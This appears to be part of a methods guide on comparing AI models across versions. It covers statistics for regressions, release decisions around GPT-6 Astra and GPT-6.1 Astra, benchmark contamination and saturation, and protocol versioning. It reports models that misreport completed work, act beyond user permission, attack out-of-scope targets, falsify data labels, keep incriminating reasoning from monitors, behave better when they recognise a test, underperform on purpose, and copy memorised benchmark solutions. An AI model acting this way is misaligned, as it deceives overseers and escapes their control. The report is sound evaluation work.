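A net gain of 10 items could come from 30 gains and 20 losses or from 60 gains and 50 losses. The average score changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the new model fails on 50 items the old model got right.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured these hidden changes with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's change in score is larger than the error of the questionnaire. In Cacioli's version, each test item takes the place of a patient. Each model answered 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics ten times each. For each item,

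RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new models. S is the measurement error of the difference:

S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), with SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − reliability)

Cacioli estimated each model's reliability by repeatedly splitting its ten answers per item into two halves and correlating the halves. An item counts as reliably changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

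| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Qwen gained 2.8 points overall, with 306 items improving and 254 getting worse. The Llama figures are less dependable because *Beyond the Mean* reports them inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives 321 improvements and 270 losses, which would be 16.1 and 13.5 percent of the items.

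The test for a reliable change is also too easy to pass on items of medium difficulty. It uses one value of S for all items, and a change of two answers in ten is enough to pass for both pairs. If two versions of a model each have a 50 percent chance of answering an item correctly, they will differ by at least two answers in ten about half the time by chance alone, so some of the reported changes must be noise.

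Most of Qwen's changes are too large for that. The median shift among its 560 changed items was 0.90, so at least 280 items moved by nine or ten answers out of ten. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that this could produce as many losses as Qwen had. But shuffling can reverse the direction of a change without reducing its size, so this result does not mean that the losses were noise.

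The gains and losses differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics items than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average might have ended up with a worse model for its purposes. All four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so leading models may change by a different amount.

A team that cares about particular subjects can set a margin for each one, but the test will need many more items. If a 500-item test has four subjects of 125 items each, the standard error within a subject is 2.8 points. A candidate would have to score at least 3.5 points higher in a subject to show that it was no more than 2 points worse.

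### "Comparable" in the GPT-5.5 Instant card

Developers often report regression checks with a significance test but no margin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on difficult conversations in eight categories of disallowed content. It describes the new model as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content. The table gives the percentage of responses without disallowed content for the five categories where it fell most.

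| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7 | 70.3 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4 | 82.7 | −7.7 | No |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 94.3 | −5.7 | No |
| Sexual content | 85.7 | 80.6 | −5.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5 | 81.0 | −3.5 | No |

Scores fell more on hate and extremism than on sexual content, yet OpenAI calls the models comparable on the first two and not on the third. Statistical significance depends on the number of items as well as the size of the drop, and the card gives no item counts for this table.

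The extremism result allows a rough estimate of the number of test items. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which considers only items where one model passed and the other failed, and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. GPT-5.3 Instant had a perfect score, so every such item was a loss for the new model. With six losses and no gains, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but with five losses it is 0.06, which is not. The fall was not significant, so if OpenAI used that level and counted each conversation once, the new model lost at most five items. Since the score fell by 5.7 points, the test set then had at most about 88 items. With so few items, a true fall of 10 points would be consistent with the data.

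A non-significant result therefore means only that the test could not rule out a difference of zero, not that the difference is small. A developer could make almost any regression "comparable" by using fewer items. To show that a candidate is no worse, the developer needs the whole interval to lie above −M, and to show equivalence, between −M and +M. With a margin of 2 points, the new model would fail on hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors however many items there were, because the measured falls exceed 2 points.

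To its credit, OpenAI defined its word where it used it and published the scores that make this criticism possible. It also added a safeguard against graphic sexual content. If the tests for the eight categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is 34 percent, so a developer shouldn't treat every fall as real. The developer could run a larger test to find out which falls are.

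OpenAI did look for more evidence about one other drop in score. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the share of messages that broke its safety policies rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. OpenAI then checked online experiments with the model and saw no increase in undesirable responses. This is better support for release than the significance test alone.

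The card uses overlapping confidence intervals to conclude that the models did not differ meaningfully on a test of gender bias. Checking for overlap is a weaker check than a paired test. If the worked example had 2,500 items with the same proportions, the old model's interval would be 78.4 to 81.6 and the new model's would be 80.5 to 83.5. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference would be 0.8 to 3.2, which excludes zero.

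### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's case for the alignment of GPT-6 Astra relied heavily on comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the largest comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, had both models continue each task from the same point, and used a monitor to flag misaligned actions. The monitor flagged Astra for severe misalignment 34 times and Sol 73 times.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were flagged for both models. The difference is 39 flags, and its standard error is at most about 10, which assumes no task was flagged for both. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, at least if the tasks are mostly independent.

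A bias that differs between the models is harder to exclude. The monitor judged misalignment from each model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Such a bias would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught severe actions less than half as reliably in Astra as in Sol. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, and Sol in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol.

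Even a fair comparison would not show whether Astra is safe enough. Its flag rate was 0.063 percent, or about 630 severe flags per million such tasks. OpenAI warns that the simulation does not directly measure safety outside the company.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they more explicitly ruled it out. If the release limit were 1 percent, Astra would fail under the first set of instructions and pass under the second.

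A model that fails in none of n independent runs may still have a true failure rate above the threshold, because the 95 percent upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/n. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw no falsified data labels from Astra in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm of inaccurate data, so the limit is 0.015 percent. That limit applies only to runs like the ones tested. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. Apollo considered these low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

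Some thresholds trigger safeguards instead of blocking a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, announced that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and so required stronger protections. OpenAI defines that threshold in words, as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Even with a frozen protocol, deciding whether test results meet such a description takes judgment.

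### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but had done poorly on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

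The first area was deception. The model sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would act without the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Jain's explanation combines a regression check with a threshold. A model can be slightly worse than a very safe predecessor and still be safe enough, so regressions alone would not rule out a release. OpenAI's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, suggests that OpenAI also had an absolute standard. The gains in capability evidently did not make up for the failure, so OpenAI did not simply average all the results into one score.

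The public also knows that OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it widely. The GPT-6 Astra card describes tests of the two behaviours that later caused trouble. One counts false statements about completed work in coding tasks. Another measures how often a model looks for a way around a warning, which Sol did in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent.

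OpenAI's public explanation does not include the figures needed to check the decision:

- GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the size of the two regressions
- the number of items and the uncertainty of the differences
- the height of the bar, and whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results
- the loss, if any, that OpenAI would have accepted in exchange for greater capability

It is also unclear which version of the tests OpenAI used. Six days before the announcement, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's card. Those results allow a fair comparison if OpenAI also tested GPT-6.1 Astra on the new versions.

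None of this suggests the decision was wrong. A large regression in honesty would justify holding back a model under almost any sensible margin, and a mistaken delay probably does less harm than a mistaken release. But outsiders can't tell whether the same rule would stop the next model, especially one with a smaller regression and more commercial value. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its caution but objects to a private company making such a decision.

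OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its ideal is a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. For a release decision, such a document could preregister the threshold and margins and give evidence that the tests measure the behaviour in question. An outside evaluator could then check both the result and the decision rule.

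## How a fixed protocol wears out

Even if a team keeps the items, prompts, settings and scorer identical for years, the scores can change in meaning because developers learn from past results, copies of the test spread online, and models improve. The table lists five ways this happens.

| What happens | Usual effect on scores | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise: the team keeps the checkpoint that scored best | The winner's score is too high | Score the winner again on fresh items |
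| Adaptation: developers use past scores to decide what to change | Scores rise faster than ability | Reveal less, and keep some items out of development |
| Contamination: test items or answers get into the training data | Scores are too high, by a different amount for each model | Private or newly written items |
| Saturation: most models get nearly everything right | Differences between models shrink | Harder items |
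| Test recognition: a model notices that it is being tested | Behaviour looks better than it is in use | Realistic tasks and samples of real use |

Rerunning an old model as a control doesn't reveal any of these problems, because they affect only the new models' scores.

### Picking the best of ten checkpoints

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 80, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 81.5 on average. If the team compares that with an unselected score of 80 for the previous model, it will report a gain of 1.5 points that doesn't exist. With 100 checkpoints, the false gain would be about 2.5 points.

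Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer is still sensible. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will on average score 2.2 points above the group's mean, and half of that lead will be due to luck.

The errors are also partly shared, because all ten checkpoints answer the same items. An unusually easy set of items raises every score and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the winner among equally good checkpoints scores about 0.8 points above its true score instead of 1.5.

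The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items, then score it and the previous model on another. Rerunning the winner on the original items corrects for luck in how it sampled its answers, but not for luck in which items suited it. A team with 1,000 items could use 500 to choose the winner and 500 to report scores. If the team dislikes the second result and switches to the runner-up, it has used the second set for selection too and needs a third set for reporting.

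### Learning from the scoreboard

Developers usually do more than pick a winner. They look at the scores, change the model, and test again, so each new model depends on what earlier scores revealed about the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Take a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

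1. Submit many sets of random answers and note each score.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50 percent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions, the majority vote would score about 61 percent on those 4,000 questions but 50 percent on new ones. Honest developers can produce a milder version of this effect by keeping every change that raised the score.

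One defence comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, needs two sets of items from the same source: a practice set that developers can study freely, and a holdout that only the software can read. Each time developers submit a model, the software does the following:

1. It computes the model's average score on both sets.
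2. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, such as 1 point, plus some random noise.
3. If they don't, it returns the practice average. Developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 1.2 points after noise. A model that scores 82.0 on the practice set and 81.3 on the holdout gets the answer 82.0. A model that scores 86.0 on the practice set and 81.5 on the holdout has overfitted to the practice set, so it gets an answer near 81.5 and uses up part of the budget. The noise limits how much anyone can learn from the answers about any single holdout item.

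Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions the software can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget. But the proof requires far more items than AI benchmarks have. To be 95 percent confident that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of one, a team would need about 5.5 million holdout items under the theorem's constants. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, but a 500-item test would still be far too small. Scores on two sets of 500 items would also differ by more than 1 point about 70 percent of the time by chance, which would quickly exhaust the budget.

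Blum and Hardt's Ladder is easier to use. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the best score shown so far by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | 80 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 80 |
| 3 | 81.6 | 82 |
| 4 | 82.7 | 82 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 83 |

Submission 2 scores no more than a point above 80, so its developers don't learn that it did slightly better than the first. This blocks the attack, which depends on detecting small differences. For k submissions and n items, the attack can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error grows at most as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a 4,000-item test, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.1.

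In another version of the Ladder, the step is one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. An in-house evaluation team could apply this by telling developers only whether their new checkpoint clearly beat the best earlier one. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes another method that returns only yes or no. The protection weakens if developers have several accounts, because each account gets its own answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five teams in one company that share their results count as five accounts.

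### How much adaptation happens in practice

The damage is often much smaller than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one already behave much like the Ladder.

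*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) is the best-known test of whether reusing a test set makes its scores misleading. Researchers had reused the photographs in ImageNet's test set for years. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original procedure, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. But the models stayed in largely the same order, and gains on the old photographs came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. Slightly harder photographs explain the drop better than adaptation to the old ones does, because the newest models didn't lose the most, even though their developers had the most old scores to learn from.

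This is good evidence that a reused test can keep ranking models correctly after its scores stop being reliable estimates of accuracy elsewhere. It is weaker evidence when some developers have better access to the test than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors too high. A rival's score would not be inflated this way if it submitted only one model, so the ranking itself would be biased.

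### Reusing 200 questions on a changing agent

Companies that test a product many times a day often can't run the full test every time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper uses the first half of 574 past runs from 52 days to choose a smaller set of questions, and the second half to test that set.

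She and Lin chose 200 questions by estimating the difficulty of every question, sorting them from easy to hard, and cutting the list into 200 roughly equal groups. They took the middle question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. A statistical model helped estimate the full score from those 200 answers. The estimates were off by an average of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for random sets of 200. A method that picks each question based on the answers so far did better, at 1.03 points. They still deployed the fixed set, partly because it is simpler and every run uses the same questions.

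The set stayed accurate when the agent changed. Without adjustment, it estimated the scores of five other families of agents with an average error of 1.47 points. A set chosen from only one day of past runs did about as well as one chosen from four weeks. But the test covered only 24 days, and the original agent was already fairly mature, so the study can't show how accurate the set would be over a year.

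It also didn't test release decisions. The reported Kendall's tau of 0.859 implies that, with 200 questions, about 7 percent of pairs of runs came out in the wrong order. Most of those pairs were probably close in score, but release decisions often involve close pairs.

She and Lin recommend choosing the questions again after any major change to the agent, and running the full benchmark occasionally. The full run can also reveal adaptation to the chosen questions. Suppose that in January the agent's estimated score was 80 from both the 200 chosen questions and the other 319. If in June it is 88 from the chosen questions and 83 from the others, developers have probably been fixing the specific failures they kept seeing.

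### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can make a test useless for its original purpose. Its 500 tasks come from public software projects, where anyone can find the original fixes. OpenAI, which had helped create the test, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

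First, many of the tests that grade the answers were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, compared with a best score at the time of 80.9 percent.

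Second, models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, in some cases word for word. The questioning didn't measure how many points each model gained from having seen answers, but GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points.

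Faulty tests and memorized solutions make each other worse. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name. A model that remembers the original fix passes, even though a good programmer who picked another name would fail. Once models have solved most of the sound tasks, their ranking depends on the faulty ones, where memory helps most.

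OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24 percent were unsolvable.

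The top score probably includes some passes that the model didn't earn. At 80.3 percent, the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By OpenAI's more conservative count, 200 tasks were broken and 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 had tests that were too lax, which would explain some of these passes. On at least 26 others, the model must have guessed or remembered something that the instructions left out or got wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

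A team can make contamination less likely by keeping items private, or by putting public items behind a password and marking them with a unique string so that developers can filter them out of their training data. To check for contamination, the team can write new items of the same kind and run old and new models on both sets. If the old models do equally well on both sets but a new model does 10 points worse on the new items, the new model was probably trained on the original items.

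### When nearly every model passes

Saturation is easier to notice. By August 2025, OpenAI's models were nearly perfect on its standard test of how they handle requests for disallowed content. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that this test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes, and that a harder set based on real conversations would replace it.

Results on StrongReject, which tests whether known tricks can get around a model's refusals, show how hard it is to compare models that score near 100 percent. On prompts about non-violent crime, OpenAI's o3 gave safe answers 98.5 percent of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 99.5 percent. The gap is only 1 point, though the newer model failed a third as often. On a 200-item test, that would be one failure instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced StrongReject with simulated attackers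 who change tactics during a conversation (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

A harder test can be biased against the models used to build it. OpenAI built its new set of conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new model each consistently fail 10 percent of prompts, with no overlap between their failures. If the team keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0 and the new one scores 100 percent, even though they are equally safe. A team can reduce this bias by collecting failures from several models, or by using the set only to compare models whose failures were not used to build it.

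In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both the bias and how long a harder test stays hard. They began with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time. Models of middling ability scored within 3 points of the average of the models used for selection, so being used for selection did not put a model at much of a disadvantage.

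Huang and colleagues fixed the set on August 24, 2026, aiming for scores around the pass mark. The seven models scored from 46.9 to 74.6 percent. By October 14, the public leaderboard had 108 models, of which 22 scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the target range lasted about six weeks. It may never have fit the strongest models, because the seven models all had open weights and the top three on the leaderboard are closed Gemini models.

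The test was still useful, because scores among models that followed the answer format differed by up to 66 points. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish how long a test's stated difficulty stays accurate from how long the test can separate models. A statement such as "a typical model scores 55 percent" needs a date, but the test can stay in use after that statement is out of date, as long as it still separates the models the team has to choose between.

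### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. If a share a of test tasks prompt this recognition, the measured failure rate is

F = a · f_aware + (1 − a) · f_unaware

where f_aware and f_unaware are the failure rates with and without recognition. In real use, the rate should be close to f_unaware. Suppose two models never fail when they recognize a test:

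| | Tasks recognized as tests | Failure rate otherwise | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 4% | 3.6% |
| New model | 60% | 9% | 3.6% |

The two models get the same scores under the same protocol, but the new one would fail more than twice as often in use. Tests of dangerous skills could instead underestimate a model, because it might do badly on purpose.

Current models already differ in how often they recognize that they are being tested. In OpenAI's coding comparison, GPT-6 Astra showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 percent. If awareness prevented every severe failure in those tasks, and the tasks were otherwise typical, then without it Astra's severe flags would rise from 34 to about 38 and Sol's from 73 to about 75, which is too small a correction to change the comparison. The correction would be larger if Astra mostly recognized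 the tasks where it was most likely to misbehave, or if it often recognized a test without writing this down.

OpenAI separately compared the models on tasks where neither showed awareness of being tested. This check is useful, but it misses unspoken awareness. It also excludes the tasks that look most like tests, which may be the most extreme ones.

Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognize. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own version of the last reply. It estimated that 99.9534 percent of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 470 violations per million outputs. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to look for large regressions. They cover only the last reply, so they can't show how a conversation would have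 developed with the new model from the start. The mix of conversations also changes over time, so OpenAI has to rerun the old model on each new sample for a fair comparison.

### Fresh questions or the same ones

If old questions wear out, a team could use new ones every time. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for 30 months with nearly 60 models. The team built a private bank of more than 220,000 university-level questions in Chinese and drew a new set of 1,000 for each evaluation. When they repeated the draw with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, the models they checked stayed in the same order.

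New questions did not prevent saturation, because they were no harder than the old ones. The top scores levelled off at around 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limits in how models store knowledge, but errors in the answers or the scoring could also produce a ceiling.

Their evidence that fixed tests had distorted the rankings is weak. It compares only six models, whose rankings correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 with those from older public tests, and none of the correlations is statistically significant. They also asked models to fill in missing parts of questions from memory. Most models completed more of the public questions than the private ones, which suggests the public tests had leaked. But o3-mini completed more questions from the private test than from any public test, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 questions on both the private test and one of the public ones.

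Drawing new questions for each model also makes comparisons less precise than paired ones, because two models no longer answer the same questions. Zhang and colleagues planned to correct for this by dividing each score by the top model's score on the same questions. But they divided every score in their main table by the same number, 93.67, which can't correct for an easy or hard draw. The bank also grew during the study, so later models drew from a different mix of questions. Zhang and colleagues have since published the whole bank, so the questions are no longer private.

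So fresh questions protect against selection, adaptation and contamination, while fixed ones make small differences easier to measure and keep a trend comparable. A team can get most of both by dividing its test into three parts:

| Part | How the team uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Stable core | Every round, with the same items | Precise comparisons and the long-term trend |
| Rotating part | Every round, with some items replaced each time | Noticing adaptation and contamination |
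| Private set | Only for the final candidate and the model it would replace | An estimate that development has not influenced |

The old and new models must both answer the current items in every part. Suppose the new model leads by 8 points on the core but by only 4 on newly written items and 3 on the private set. Then about half of its lead on the core probably comes from familiarity with the items. If each part has 500 items and each lead has a standard error of 1.4 points, the 4-point gap between the core and the new items is about two standard errors, so the team should check whether it recurs in the next round.

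If the team also wants a trend from the rotating part, it has to link each version to the last, so it should replace only some items at a time. Developers can use the retired items for practice.

The private set stays private only if few people can use it. The team should decide in advance who may run it and how often, and log every run. Developers should get only a pass or fail, because item-level results would let them fix the specific failures. Testing a hosted model also sends the questions to its provider, so the team needs an agreement that the provider won't store or train on them. After several releases have depended on the same private set, the team should move it into the rotating part and write a new one.

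## Changing the protocol without losing comparability

Replacing worn-out items changes the protocol, and so does fixing a bug or giving agents more time. A team can make such a change and still compare models across it if it follows five steps:

1. Decide whether the change could alter scores.
2. If it could, raise the comparability version, a version number that exists to mark such changes.
3. Choose between a backfill, which re-runs older models on the new version, and a freeze, which runs new models on the old one.
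4. Run a bridge study, in which the same models take both versions, to measure the effect of the change.
5. Publish the old series and the new one, and label every score with its version.

### Which edits count

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of more than 200 tests, gives each test a version such as 3-D. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, the number is the comparability version, and the letter tracks the interface, meaning the commands and settings people use to run the test.

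| Edit to version 3-D | New version | Are old scores still comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a setting from `max_toks` to `max_tokens` | 3-E | Yes |
| Change the prompt, dataset, scoring rule or time limit | 4-D | Perhaps not |
| Both | 4-E | Perhaps not |

Contributors raise the version number whenever an edit could affect results, even if nobody has shown that it did. Failing to raise it when results have changed can put a false gain on a chart, which is worse than making someone check the changelog unnecessarily.

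According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, two results with the same task version number are comparable. That holds only if the rest of the protocol, such as the provider and the run options, also stayed the same.

### A longer time limit in MLE-bench

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the choice between backfill and freeze with MLE-bench, in which agents enter old machine-learning competitions. Version 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes and let users set the processor and memory. In the example, a team has tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4. The table gives the percentage of competitions with a valid entry. The scores are illustrative, not measured results for either model.

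| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0 | 95.5 |

In the team's two original runs, GPT-5 leads by 4.6 points. Running GPT-4o on version 4 (a backfill) reduces the lead to 3.5 points, and running GPT-5 on version 3 (a freeze) reduces it to 3.1. The new version would therefore explain between a quarter and a third of the apparent gain. The scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so with real data of this size the team couldn't tell which model was better.

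In another example from Inspect Evals, GPT-4o submitted valid entries in 90.9 percent of competitions on both versions, but the share of competitions in which it won a medal rose from 18.2 percent on version 3 to 31.8 percent on version 4. A team that looked only at valid entries would conclude that the longer limit had no effect. The rise in medals is also weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 competitions, which would mean four medals on version 3 and seven on version 4. Even if the model gained three medals and lost none, a split that uneven would occur a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

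Backfilling is usually better when the change repaired a fault, because a freeze would keep scoring new models with the faulty version. A freeze suits a team with a long archive and a single new candidate. A backfill takes one run for each older model the team still wants to compare, so 12 older models take 12 runs in total. Running each new model on both versions takes one extra run per model, which adds up to more than the backfill from the 13th new model onwards.

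Each option can also become impossible. A freeze requires an old version that still works. The team can use the changelog to find the old code and install it, but the data may no longer be available. MLE-bench's version 3-A dropped a competition about right whales because it had become unavailable, so teams could no longer run a new model on the full earlier test.

A backfill is possible only if the old models still run. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions on a large online marketplace. Developers announced a version's retirement at a median age of 11 months and stopped serving it at 16. A team that relies on hosted models therefore has roughly five months after the announcement to run a retiring model on a new protocol.

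### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR made a much larger change in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a new set of tasks and a move from Vivaria, METR's own evaluation software, to Inspect, the framework that Inspect Evals uses.

The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the definition or the human time estimate of 53 others. That left 102 unchanged, less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

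METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The new estimates for two of the 14, o1-preview and the March 2023 GPT-4, come from runs of the new tasks on the old software before the models were retired.

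METR's announcement gives both estimates for seven models. The table shows their 50 percent time horizons in minutes.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
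| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The horizons of the two oldest models fell and those of the five newer ones rose, so the gap between the two groups widened. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as the November 2023 GPT-4's under the old version and 89 times as long under the new one.

The trend became steeper for the same reason. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but different sets of models, so the choice of models may account for part of the change.

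The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR joined the new series to the old one by reusing the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Both trends therefore share three points at the early end of the chart, where they have the most influence on the slope.

The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, that interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites share many tasks, so the difference between the two estimates could still be real. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A written rule specifying, for example, the share of long tasks and the skills to cover would have made the two suites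 more alike.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason why the two GPT-4 estimates fell so far. Fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks showed that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Both GPT-4 horizons lie in that range. If a 4-minute task is about as hard for a model as an 8-minute one, a small change in the model's success rate can halve or double its horizon. A tenfold rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 also takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

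### Testing the new software separately

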